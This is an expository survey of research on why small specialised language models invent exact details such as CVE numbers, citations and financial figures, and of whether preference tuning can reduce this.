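# Fabricated facts in small specialised language models, and preference tuning as a remedy

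## What small specialised models are, and which of their errors matter most

A small specialised language model is a text-generating program, compact enough to run on one machine, that developers have trained further on material from a single field such as medicine, law, finance or computer security. Such models often get the gist of an answer right but an exact detail wrong, such as a drug dose, a filing deadline or the registry number of a software flaw. One remedy developers try is preference tuning. They show the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjust it to make the better one more probable.

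A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that come next in that text become more probable. Google DeepMind pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). What a language model can recall about the world is spread across its parameters, mixed with what it has learned about grammar and style, rather than stored in a separate table of facts.

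There is no agreed upper size limit for a "small" model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, and other definitions that require only that the model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes the use of such models in a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion. Here the term covers a wider range, roughly 0.5 to 14 billion. The number matters mainly because it affects how much memory a model needs. At the usual precision a parameter takes two bytes, so the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) needs 24 GB, or 7.65 GB after quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. One good graphics card can hold that. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the same report's ranking, has 1.6 trillion parameters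 and would need about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each.

### How a general model becomes a specialist

One way to specialise a small model is to continue pretraining it on the field's own texts. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model further on 5.1 billion tokens of security writing, filtered from 4 tebibytes of scraped web content. Its score at sorting software flaws into categories rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, about the same as a Llama model almost nine times its size (70.9%). But its score did not change on one of the four security tests, and it fell by about a point on another and by 2.4 points on a broad test of general knowledge.

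The other common route is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Developers often do both. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) turned the same security model into a chat assistant through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning.

A current example of the second route is CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM security models with 4 to 20 billion parameters (the largest is too big to count as small here). *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) explains why a security team would want one. The team's data are sensitive, and compliance rules often require them to stay on the premises. The volume of data is huge, so cost matters. The safety guardrails on commercial models also interfere with legitimate security work.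 *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) likewise ruled out models too large to run locally, because data had to stay in-house. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) adds offline access and control over the exact version as reasons, but warns that running a model locally does not by itself guarantee privacy, because logs, disks and telemetry can still leak.

Levi and colleagues built CyberPal 2.0 from a collection of security questions and answers. Experts, assisted by software, defined the steps that a good answer to each type of task should follow. A larger model then rewrote the answers to follow those steps, drawing on retrieved documents and web pages, and the small models were trained on the rewritten answers. Across nine security benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 72.7%, compared with 65.2% for the general-purpose model of the same size and family.

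### Answering from memory and answering from a text

An average of that kind does not show how often a model makes things up. Fabrication here means stating an exact detail as fact when neither the source text nor the world supports it. The literature mostly uses the broader word "hallucination", with varying meanings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, compares answers given from memory with the model's training data instead of with the truth, so an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated web page would pass. Professional use depends on domain-critical facts, which are exact details that would change what the professional does if they were wrong. For a pharmacist, an outdated dose is an error even if it matches the training data.

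It matters a lot whether a model has to answer from its parameters or from a text it is given. Security staff refer to software flaws by their numbers in a public registry, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Suppose a user asks a model for the CVE number of the 2021 flaw nicknamed Log4Shell, and the model has no document or search tool. This is a closed-book task, because the model has to produce the answer, CVE-2021-44228, from its parameters. If the user pastes in the vendor's advisory, which contains the number, and asks the same question, the task is source-grounded, and the model only has to find the number and copy it.

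A model that gets the closed-book question wrong may never have learned the number, and training it to be careful won't supply it. The model should either look the number up or decline to give it. When a model gets the source-grounded question wrong, the right number was in the source, but the model misread it, miscopied it, or filled a gap from memory. A developer can reasonably hope to train out these errors.

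Source-grounded errors are also easier to catch, since a program can compare the answer with the source. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) did this for network intrusion detection rules written by language models. It counted a rule as hallucinated if the rule contained an internet address that was not in the supplied material, or cited a CVE number that was neither in that material nor logically linked to one that was. In network scenarios without a proof-of-concept exploit, almost no model had a hallucination rate above 10%, and several produced no hallucinated rules.

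Google DeepMind reports that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 4.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and 70.1% on FACTS Grounding, where it answers from a supplied document. The two tests differ in difficulty and grading, so the gap between the scores is not an exact measure. But even the 27-billion-parameter version scored only 10.0% on SimpleQA.

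The CyberPal results are weak evidence that fine-tuning teaches reading and not facts, although the scores seem to show a similar contrast. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model added 31.2 points on a test that supplies the description of a flaw and asks for its category, but only 0.4 points on CyberMetric, which Levi and colleagues class as closed-book. However, the model already scored 87.4% on CyberMetric before any security training, which left little room for improvement, and it gained 7.8 points on another test of security knowledge without documents. CyberMetric is also multiple-choice, and a model that can recognise the correct answer among the options may still invent one when it has to write the detail unaided.

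### Why exact details are a special case

The category test also involves codes, but these codes have meanings. CWE-287, from a catalogue of software weaknesses, stands for improper authentication, so someone who understands the flaw can work out that the code fits. The correct code can also be debatable. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) describes an authentication bypass in a file-transfer product that the US National Vulnerability Database files under CWE-425, "direct request". The fine-tuned model chose CWE-287, which is arguably more intuitive.

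This kind of argument doesn't work for a CVE number. MITRE's *CVE ID Syntax Change (Archived)* gives the format as "CVE prefix + Year + Arbitrary Digits". Because the digits are arbitrary, nobody can work them out from a description of the flaw, however good. An identifier in this strict sense is a string that names one item in a registry and can't be derived from the item itself.

A model therefore learns the form easily, because the form repeats in every example, but learns the content badly, because the content follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish spelling, which models master, from birthdays, which they do not. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, to give Kalai's birthday as day and month, but only if known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong. *Less Is More* lists a related failure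 among small models on phones, where the output is valid JSON (a standard data format) but contains the wrong values.

An identifier has to be exactly right. A revenue figure that is off by a rounding error may do no harm, and a dose can have some tolerance, but a CVE number that is off by one digit refers to a different flaw or to none. MITRE's *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax (Archived)* (2014) documents this problem in ordinary software. Some programs assumed that the last part of the number had four digits and cut CVE-2014-12345 down to CVE-2014-1234, a valid number for an unrelated problem, without warning the user. As a precaution, MITRE left CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199 unissued, so that certain truncated numbers would match no record and cause a visible error. A near miss can be worse than a wild guess because it is more likely to bring up a genuine record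 about something else, while a wild guess may fail on lookup.

A CVE number contains nothing that would reveal an error. In 2013 the CVE board voted down a design with a check digit, which is what lets a payment form reject a mistyped card number. The surrounding prose doesn't help either. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) observes that fabricated CVEs appear with the same confidence as genuine analysis. To be safe, a reader has to look up every identifier, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

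### ChatGPT and the hundred fake CVE numbers

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) shows how little a reader can tell from the text itself. The study used 100 real CVE numbers and 100 fake ones to test whether ChatGPT could write a security advisory from the number alone, tell real numbers from fake, and identify the number from the text of an advisory. ChatGPT is a commercial service built on OpenAI's large models, not a small model. The study does not name a version. It ran from April to June 2024, and OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) introduced GPT-4o on 13 May, so the answers may well come from more than one model. All of them are old by now, and the figures are no guide to current systems.

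ChatGPT produced a plausible advisory for 96% of the real vulnerability numbers and 97% of the fake ones, according to *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. A single rater judged whether each text was believable as an advisory, a much weaker test than whether it described the right flaw, so the 96% is not an accuracy rate. The 97% is more damaging because a fake number has no correct advisory, which means all 97 texts were entirely fabricated. With the two rates only one percentage point apart, getting a plausible advisory doesn't help a reader tell whether the number is real.

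The request probably contributed, since asking for an advisory implies that there is a flaw to describe. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites earlier work in which models given harmless code similarly wrote vulnerability reports about it.

When asked instead to give the CVE number for an advisory, ChatGPT returned a number that does not exist 6% of the time, according to the study's abstract. This figure excludes the more dangerous mistake of returning a real number that belongs to a different flaw.

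### Preference pairs and out-of-distribution tests

A preference pair consists of one prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For the fake numbers above, the prompt might ask for an advisory on a CVE that does not exist. The chosen answer would state that the model cannot confirm any such record, and the rejected answer would be a fluent invention. Supervised fine-tuning would use only the chosen answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method most relevant here, uses both. It widens the gap in probability between them, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. DPO is appealing because the developer can show the model exactly which output to avoid. Kalai and colleagues cite it among several methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Those errors recur in much the same form,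 whereas invented identifiers are different every time, so a pair that rejects one carries no direct information about the next. DPO's effect on invented identifiers therefore depends largely on whether the model learns a general habit of holding back or only learns to avoid the strings it has seen.

An out-of-distribution test uses prompts that differ from the training prompts in some stated respect, such as new items, another field or another task. *Predicting CVSS and CWE* tested its models on a year of CVE records withheld from training, and *HackerSignal* (2026), a security benchmark, includes a task in which no CVE appears in both the training and the test data. Both test new items, which is the mildest kind of change. Changing the type of text can make the test much harder. *HackerSignal* masked the CVE numbers in 1,964 posts from hacker forums and had search models look for the matching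 entries among 340,536 official descriptions. On a scale where 1 means that the right entry always comes first, the best model scored 0.078. The benchmark's best-known comparison figure, for queries from more orderly sources, was 0.711.

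## Why small models invent identifiers and figures

How much preference tuning can help with invented identifiers depends on why the right number is missing from the model's parameters and why the model gives a number anyway. The number is more likely to be missing if the model is small and if the training text rarely mentioned it. Whether the model answers anyway depends more on how developers train and score models.

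### Model size and topic frequency

Scholarly references make a good test because, like CVE numbers, they have a fixed format, their contents can't be deduced, and anyone can look them up. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and the verification service SourceVerify searched for each one in sources such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

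The service compared each reference with the record it found, field by field. The title and the identifier each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field scored 1, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, an unconfirmed field 0, and a contradicted field −1. Missing fields did not count, and a negative total became zero. Smith and colleagues then multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic. This is lenient by professional standards, because a relevant reference that is perfect except for a wrong identifier still gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although the identifier would lead the reader to the wrong work.

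For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the parameter count in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best fit had α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of malaria prevention (13,463 works), the sum inside the brackets is −1.95 and the predicted quality is 0.12. A model with 80 billion parameters would reach 0.38 on the same topic, while the smaller model would reach only 0.18 on a topic with ten times as many works.

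Near its middle, the curve is almost a straight line, which makes the trade-off between size and frequency easier to see. Smith and colleagues report that quality rises by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in size within the Llama family, and by 0.080 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency across families. A tenfold increase in size therefore raises quality as much as 0.224/0.080 = 2.8 tenfold increases in frequency, or a factor of about 630. This estimate is rough because the two slopes come from different sets of models. The coefficients of the full formula give a factor of about 1,650. The estimate also doesn't show how often a developer should repeat one identifier, because a topic with more works has more mentions of each fact but also more facts.

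Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap. A larger model has more directions, so its facts overlap less, and a fact that appears often in the training data is stored more strongly. The data fit this account but do not prove it, since the study did not vary model size or fact frequency experimentally.

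The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. That leaves a lot unexplained, as the models in the small range show:

| Model | Parameters | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.078 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 0.082 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 8 billion | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.322 |
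| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning off | 14 billion | 0.227 |

The scores of two models of the same size differ sixfold, and the weaker one scores below a model with an eighth of its parameters. The choice of base model can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 0.107 but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's to 0.174.

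The straight line doesn't fit the bottom of the curve, where several of these models are. There, models fill in a citation template with common names and titles. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Models higher up the curve invent fewer works outright and more often get details of real ones wrong. Of Llama 3.1 8B's references, 30% were fully correct, 42% had no confirmed counterpart, and many of the rest cited a real paper with some wrong details.

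The line also flattens at the top, at least for well-covered topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic; the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the data, but they suggest that using a bigger model is not a practical way to fix errors about rare facts.

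SourceVerify, the grader, is a possible weak point because Matthew Smith co-founded it. The other four authors checked it against human ratings that excluded Smith's. Its results matched the human ratings 94.4% of the time, and every mismatch was a real paper it had failed to confirm. It confirmed no invented papers, so it probably did not inflate the scores.

The set-up made the task easier because the models could choose the references they remembered best. Correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the base model with 405 billion parameters. A model asked for the CVE number of a particular flaw can't choose an easier flaw instead.

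Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar dependence on size using 1,400 short factual questions, such as the founding year of a museum or the subfield of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. On the fitted line, a model with 1 billion parameters scores about 24% and one with 10 billion about 40%. The line's R² of 0.910 is partly due to how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size and dropped the roughly 15% on which a smaller model succeeded and a larger one failed, which left questions where size tends to help.

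Li's comparison over time is more useful to a developer choosing a small model, because it suggests that a new model may reason far better than its predecessor but remember little more. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, and under a proposed rule, the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept pace, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the uncertainty allows for a rise of up to about 4 points a year.

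### Whether a small model has room for a registry

Measurements of storage capacity do not support the idea that small models invent identifiers and figures because they have no room to store the real ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how many bits of the content they had stored. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits of fact per parameter. If the same ratio holds for larger models, 1 billion parameters can hold up to about 2 billion bits.

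Specifying one of 100,000 five-digit numbers takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A registry of 400,000 such numbers, slightly more than the number of CVE descriptions in the *HackerSignal* benchmark, contains about 6.6 million bits, which is a third of one percent of the model's capacity.

This count omits the bits needed to store which flaw each number belongs to. The formula that Allen-Zhu and Li use includes the equivalent, counting people's names as well as the facts about them. But even if recognising a flaw took ten times as many bits as its number, the whole registry would need about 73 million bits, less than 4% of the capacity. Quantisation does not change the conclusion. Compressing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter barely reduced their capacity, and compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would still leave 700 million bits.

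The models stored 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li describe facts seen 100 times as rare, but 100 mentions would be a lot for an obscure CVE number, which may appear only in an official record, a vendor's advisory and a few copies. Their paper gives no capacity figure for facts seen once or ten times.

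Other text in the training data can greatly reduce how many useful facts a model learns. In another experiment, only an eighth of the training text described the people whose facts counted. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared at all. The models learned almost nothing about this larger group, but including it cut their capacity for the useful facts about twentyfold at 100 exposures. Even at 300 exposures, capacity was only a third of what 100 exposures had achieved without the extra text. When the extra text instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. The damage came from varied facts that hardly ever recur, which are common in web text.

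If capacity fell twentyfold, from 1 bit per parameter to 0.05, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 50 million bits, too few for the registry and its descriptions, which need 73 million. The exact figures are unreliable because this estimate combines an assumption about the descriptions with an experiment on invented people. Real conditions are probably less favourable, since security identifiers make up far less than an eighth of general web text and most appear far fewer than 100 times.

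Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold by putting a special token in front of every useful passage. They suggest that adding a website's domain name to its pages in the training data could have a similar effect.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real registry data on 10 million companies, with fields such as the official credit number, the legal representative and the registered capital. They trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters to produce the exact value of a field from the company's name. The model they used to test repetition memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and its gains levelled off only at about 1,000 passes. Larger models may need fewer passes, but the study did not test this. General pretraining usually makes about one pass, so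 a fact is repeated mainly by appearing in many different documents.

Later training can also erase what a model learned earlier. In one test, a model trained only on credit numbers reproduced 30.7% of them, but none after further training on the names of legal representatives. Forgetting is unlikely to be this complete in pretraining, which mixes its material, but a number that appears only early on is at risk because every training step adjusts the same parameters to fit the current text.

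Whether a model recalls an identifier also depends on the direction of the question. Lu and colleagues trained models both to give a company's credit number and to name the company from the number. The models learned the two directions almost as unrelated facts, and training on both at once more than halved the share they memorised. A security model that can describe CVE-2021-44228 may therefore fail to give that number when a user asks about Log4Shell.

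Other fields in the table show why invented figures look plausible. When the researchers tested a model on companies it had not seen, it could often estimate a rough range for the registered capital from the company's name. It predicted tens of thousands of yuan for a fruit shop and tens of millions or more for an investment company. A language model asked for a revenue figure can also produce a number of the right magnitude without having stored the true one. A reader who checks only whether the figure is plausible will not notice the error. Identifiers cannot be estimated this way, so the model has to memorise each one separately.

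Size still matters because a registry is only a tiny part of a model's training text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain somewhat less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, about what 7 billion parameters can hold under ideal conditions. A model with 1 billion parameters could hold a seventh of that, enough for almost any one registry but not for everything in its training text. Which facts it retains depends largely on how often they are repeated. A developer could in principle make a small model memorise a registry by repeating it hundreds of times, although training on unfamiliar facts can itself increase fabrication. Models also sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is absent from the model.

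### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some fabrication would occur even with unlimited capacity and perfect training text. They start from pretraining, which rewards good prediction. A good predictor is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them.

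Suppose that a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and that 200 of these birthdays appear nowhere else in it. A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing estimate, implies that about 200 of the next 1,000 such statements would also give birthdays that are new to the collection. A calibrated model has to leave about 20% of its probability for them. But it has no way to tell which of the unseen birthdays are true. Since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements. Leaving out two correction terms, the result is:

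fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

Kalai and Vempala proved this for a model that generates text without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It uses the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With 99% probability,

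error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For five-digit identifiers E is 99,999, so the second term is negligible. But the third term is about 0.18 with 400,000 training examples, so the bound implies some errors only if the singleton rate is above about 18%. With 100 million examples, the third term falls to about 0.015.

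The two proofs rest on slightly different assumptions. The table lists the main ones and shows how well they fit an identifier that appears more than once in the training text.

| Assumption | Fit |
|---|---|
| No pattern leads from the question to the answer | Good for the digits of a CVE number, less so for the year, which the context may reveal |
| Wrong answers far outnumber right ones | Good |
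| Before training, no possible answer is much more likely than another | Rough, because registries do not issue numbers at random |
| The training text contains no errors | Poor, but errors in the text would tend to make the model worse |
| Training examples are independent draws from an unchanging source | Poor, because websites copy one another and registries grow |
| The model is calibrated | Reasonable after pretraining, often poor after later tuning |
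| The fact appears exactly once | False, so the identifier adds nothing to the bound |

The last row matters most. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about scholarly references, which usually appear in several places. They argue that statistics alone do not force a model to invent these references, so there must be another cause, for instance limited capacity. Smith and colleagues found that models of every size invented references, which shows how much fabrication such other causes can produce. The same reasoning applies to any CVE number that appears in both the official record and a vendor's advisory.

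As a counterpart to their bound, Kalai and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, there is an efficient learning method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. Such a method learns a number mentioned twice as well as one mentioned a thousand times. The small networks in the company experiment needed dozens of repetitions, so their errors reflect the limits of real training rather than a statistical law.

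The theory does account for such limits. It treats the model as a classifier that separates valid answers from invalid ones, and shows that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the share of answers that even the best model of its type would misclassify. This "poor model" bound holds however often a fact appears. But the paper does not calculate the bound for any actual small language model, so it cannot be used to predict how often one will invent a CVE number.

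Neither result makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is useless and badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning can likewise lower the fabrication rate below the bound if it shifts probability from guesses to abstentions.

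Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They first trained a very simple model, which chooses each item based on the one before it, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four older language models, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, on invented biographies. These models also fabricated less when fewer facts in the data appeared only once.

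This supports the predicted direction, but it does not show that going from one mention to two has a special effect. The samples with fewer one-off facts also repeated the other facts more often, so the benefit may come from repetition in general. Based on the company experiment, one would expect the same result.

Miao and Kearns also tried miscalibrating the models on purpose. When they repeated a random 5% of the training biographies ten times in the last stage of training, T5-Small's fabrication rate fell by about 40%. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start, while late repetition made them worse.

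The reduction also has little value for someone who needs a particular number. Miao and Kearns measured fabrication in freely generated text, so a model could improve by writing more often about the people it had learned well. When they prompted T5-Small for a specific detail, such as a named person's birthday, its error rate stayed roughly the same after the intervention, but kept falling slowly without it. A developer who wants fewer wrong CVE numbers should therefore test with questions about specific flaws, not with free text.

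### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of making one up. Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication partly to tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess at a CVE number has a 1% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.01 points on average on such a test, and abstaining scores zero. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will tend to get one that guesses.

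Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess now loses about 8.9 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* shows how this kind of scoring can mislead. Li scored both wrong answers and refusals as zero because the aim was to measure how much a model remembers. With reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, not lost knowledge. Anyone choosing between the two versions by this score alone would pick the one that guesses more often.

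The argument about scoring applies to any identifier the model is unsure of, even one that appeared many times in the training text but that the model failed to retain. It assumes that developers tune their models towards such tests. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the tests' popularity. They did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

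## How training on a field can increase fabrication

Specialising a model can add to this guessing. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, even if it had no earlier source for the facts in them. The resulting model may write like a specialist but fabricate far more than the general model did.

### Invented amounts in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters. They prepared about 3,500 training examples: 1,000 that taught financial style through summaries, key points and risk factors, 500 that answered questions about financial concepts, and 2,000 that asked for calculations such as growth rates and margins. They trained a "style model" on only the style examples and a "mixed model" on all three kinds. For both they used QLoRA, which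 saves memory by freezing the original parameters in compressed form and training a small set of added ones.

The original model and the two trained ones then summarised 240 financial texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the securities regulator. Half of the texts contained no amounts of money or other absolute quantities, although some gave percentages. A program searched the summaries for three levels of fabrication, from easy to hard to detect:

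| Share of summaries with | Original | Style | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: an invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: an invented quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: an unsupported claim without a figure, such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives 98% for the mixed model's overt fabrications, but the results tables give 90.8%. The lower figure is the one to use because it matches the tables' count of 218 summaries out of 240.

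Only the top row is reliable. Two annotators checked a sample of the outputs, and Li and Liu compared the program with the labels on which both agreed. The program missed 1.1% of the overt fabrications and wrongly flagged 13.0% of the summaries that had none. In six of its seven false alarms, the original model had correctly copied amounts from a 10-K filing, so that model's true rate is probably below 5.4%. The program missed almost half of the covert-explicit cases. Most of the original model's 17.9% in the bottom row is faithful paraphrase, such as writing that margins "remained stable" when that was also in the source.

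The counts for each type of text are more informative than the totals:

| Summaries with an overt fabrication | Original | Style | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text without amounts (80) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10-K excerpt without amounts (40) | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic text with amounts (80) | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| 10-K excerpt with amounts (40) | 14 | 36 | 34 |

(The first two columns add up to 15 and 199, slightly more than the reported percentages imply.)

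The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts without amounts, where any amount in the summary must be invented. Style training alone was enough to cause the increase in fabrication. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, the style model in 96.7% and the mixed model in 90.0%.

Li and Liu also conclude that training on calculations makes fabrication worse. Their data support this only for synthetic texts that contain amounts, where the count rose from 47 to 76. On the 10-K excerpts, the mixed model invented amounts in 62 of 80 summaries, fewer than the style model's 72.

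The mixed model also had 3.5 times as much training data as the style model. To separate the effect of volume from that of content, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 style examples. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% for the style model, so more data of the same kind did not seem to increase fabrication. But in all 27 of the synthetic cases that Li and Liu report, this version repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. The sentence was usually correct, and repeating it left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu accept that this exaggerates the drop from 82.5%. It should also exaggerate the 26-point gap between this version and the mixed model, although they treat that gap as unaffected.

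### Stock figures

The trained models inserted the same figures into summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the style model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of the mixed model's. The original model never produced either figure. One test text, from the chip company NVIDIA, reported that data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both trained models wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, and they changed the growth rate, one to 13% and the other to 11%.

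Li and Liu call this template injection. Better arithmetic would not help, because these texts contained nothing to calculate. In a separate test, a version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none. Li and Liu did not test that version on summaries.

The two trained models tended to use different stock figures, which suggests that the figures came from their training data, but Li and Liu did not trace them to particular examples. If some example summaries contained amounts that were not in their source texts, the models learned from them to add unsupported amounts. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the amounts in each example answer with those in its source.

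The effect may differ in size in other projects. Li and Liu tested one base model, and their style examples were synthetic and probably quite uniform, which would make stock phrases easy to learn. A more varied dataset might increase fabrication much less.

A developer could easily miss this kind of damage. On a five-point quality scale, with ten test cases per task, the style model scored 4.9 at extracting key points, compared with 3.8 for the original, and 4.4 at listing risk factors, compared with 3.6. Only its summaries were worse, scoring 1.6 compared with 4.7.

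### New names in a software library

Li and Liu's models were given the source text. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) studied a closed-book case, in which the model had no source text to consult. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to appear in its pretraining data.

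GPT-4 graded about 82% of the model's answers to held-out questions as correct. (The test set had 140 questions, but the reported percentages fit a total of 98.) These questions were very similar to the training questions, and the grading also compared each answer with the answer to the closest training question. Some of the wrong answers were plausible inventions. When the researchers asked whether Lamini could work with audio and video, the model said it could, although the library mainly handles text.

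Porwal and colleagues then tested the model on 39 names from the library, mostly of functions, the commands that programmers call. Of these, 23 were descriptive names that indicate their purpose, such as "add_data", and 16 were less common names, such as "test_cache". The model correctly explained 20 of the descriptive names and 3 of the less common ones. For the names it had explained correctly, the researchers next described what each one does and asked the model for the name. It produced 9 of the 20 descriptive names and none of the 3 less common ones.

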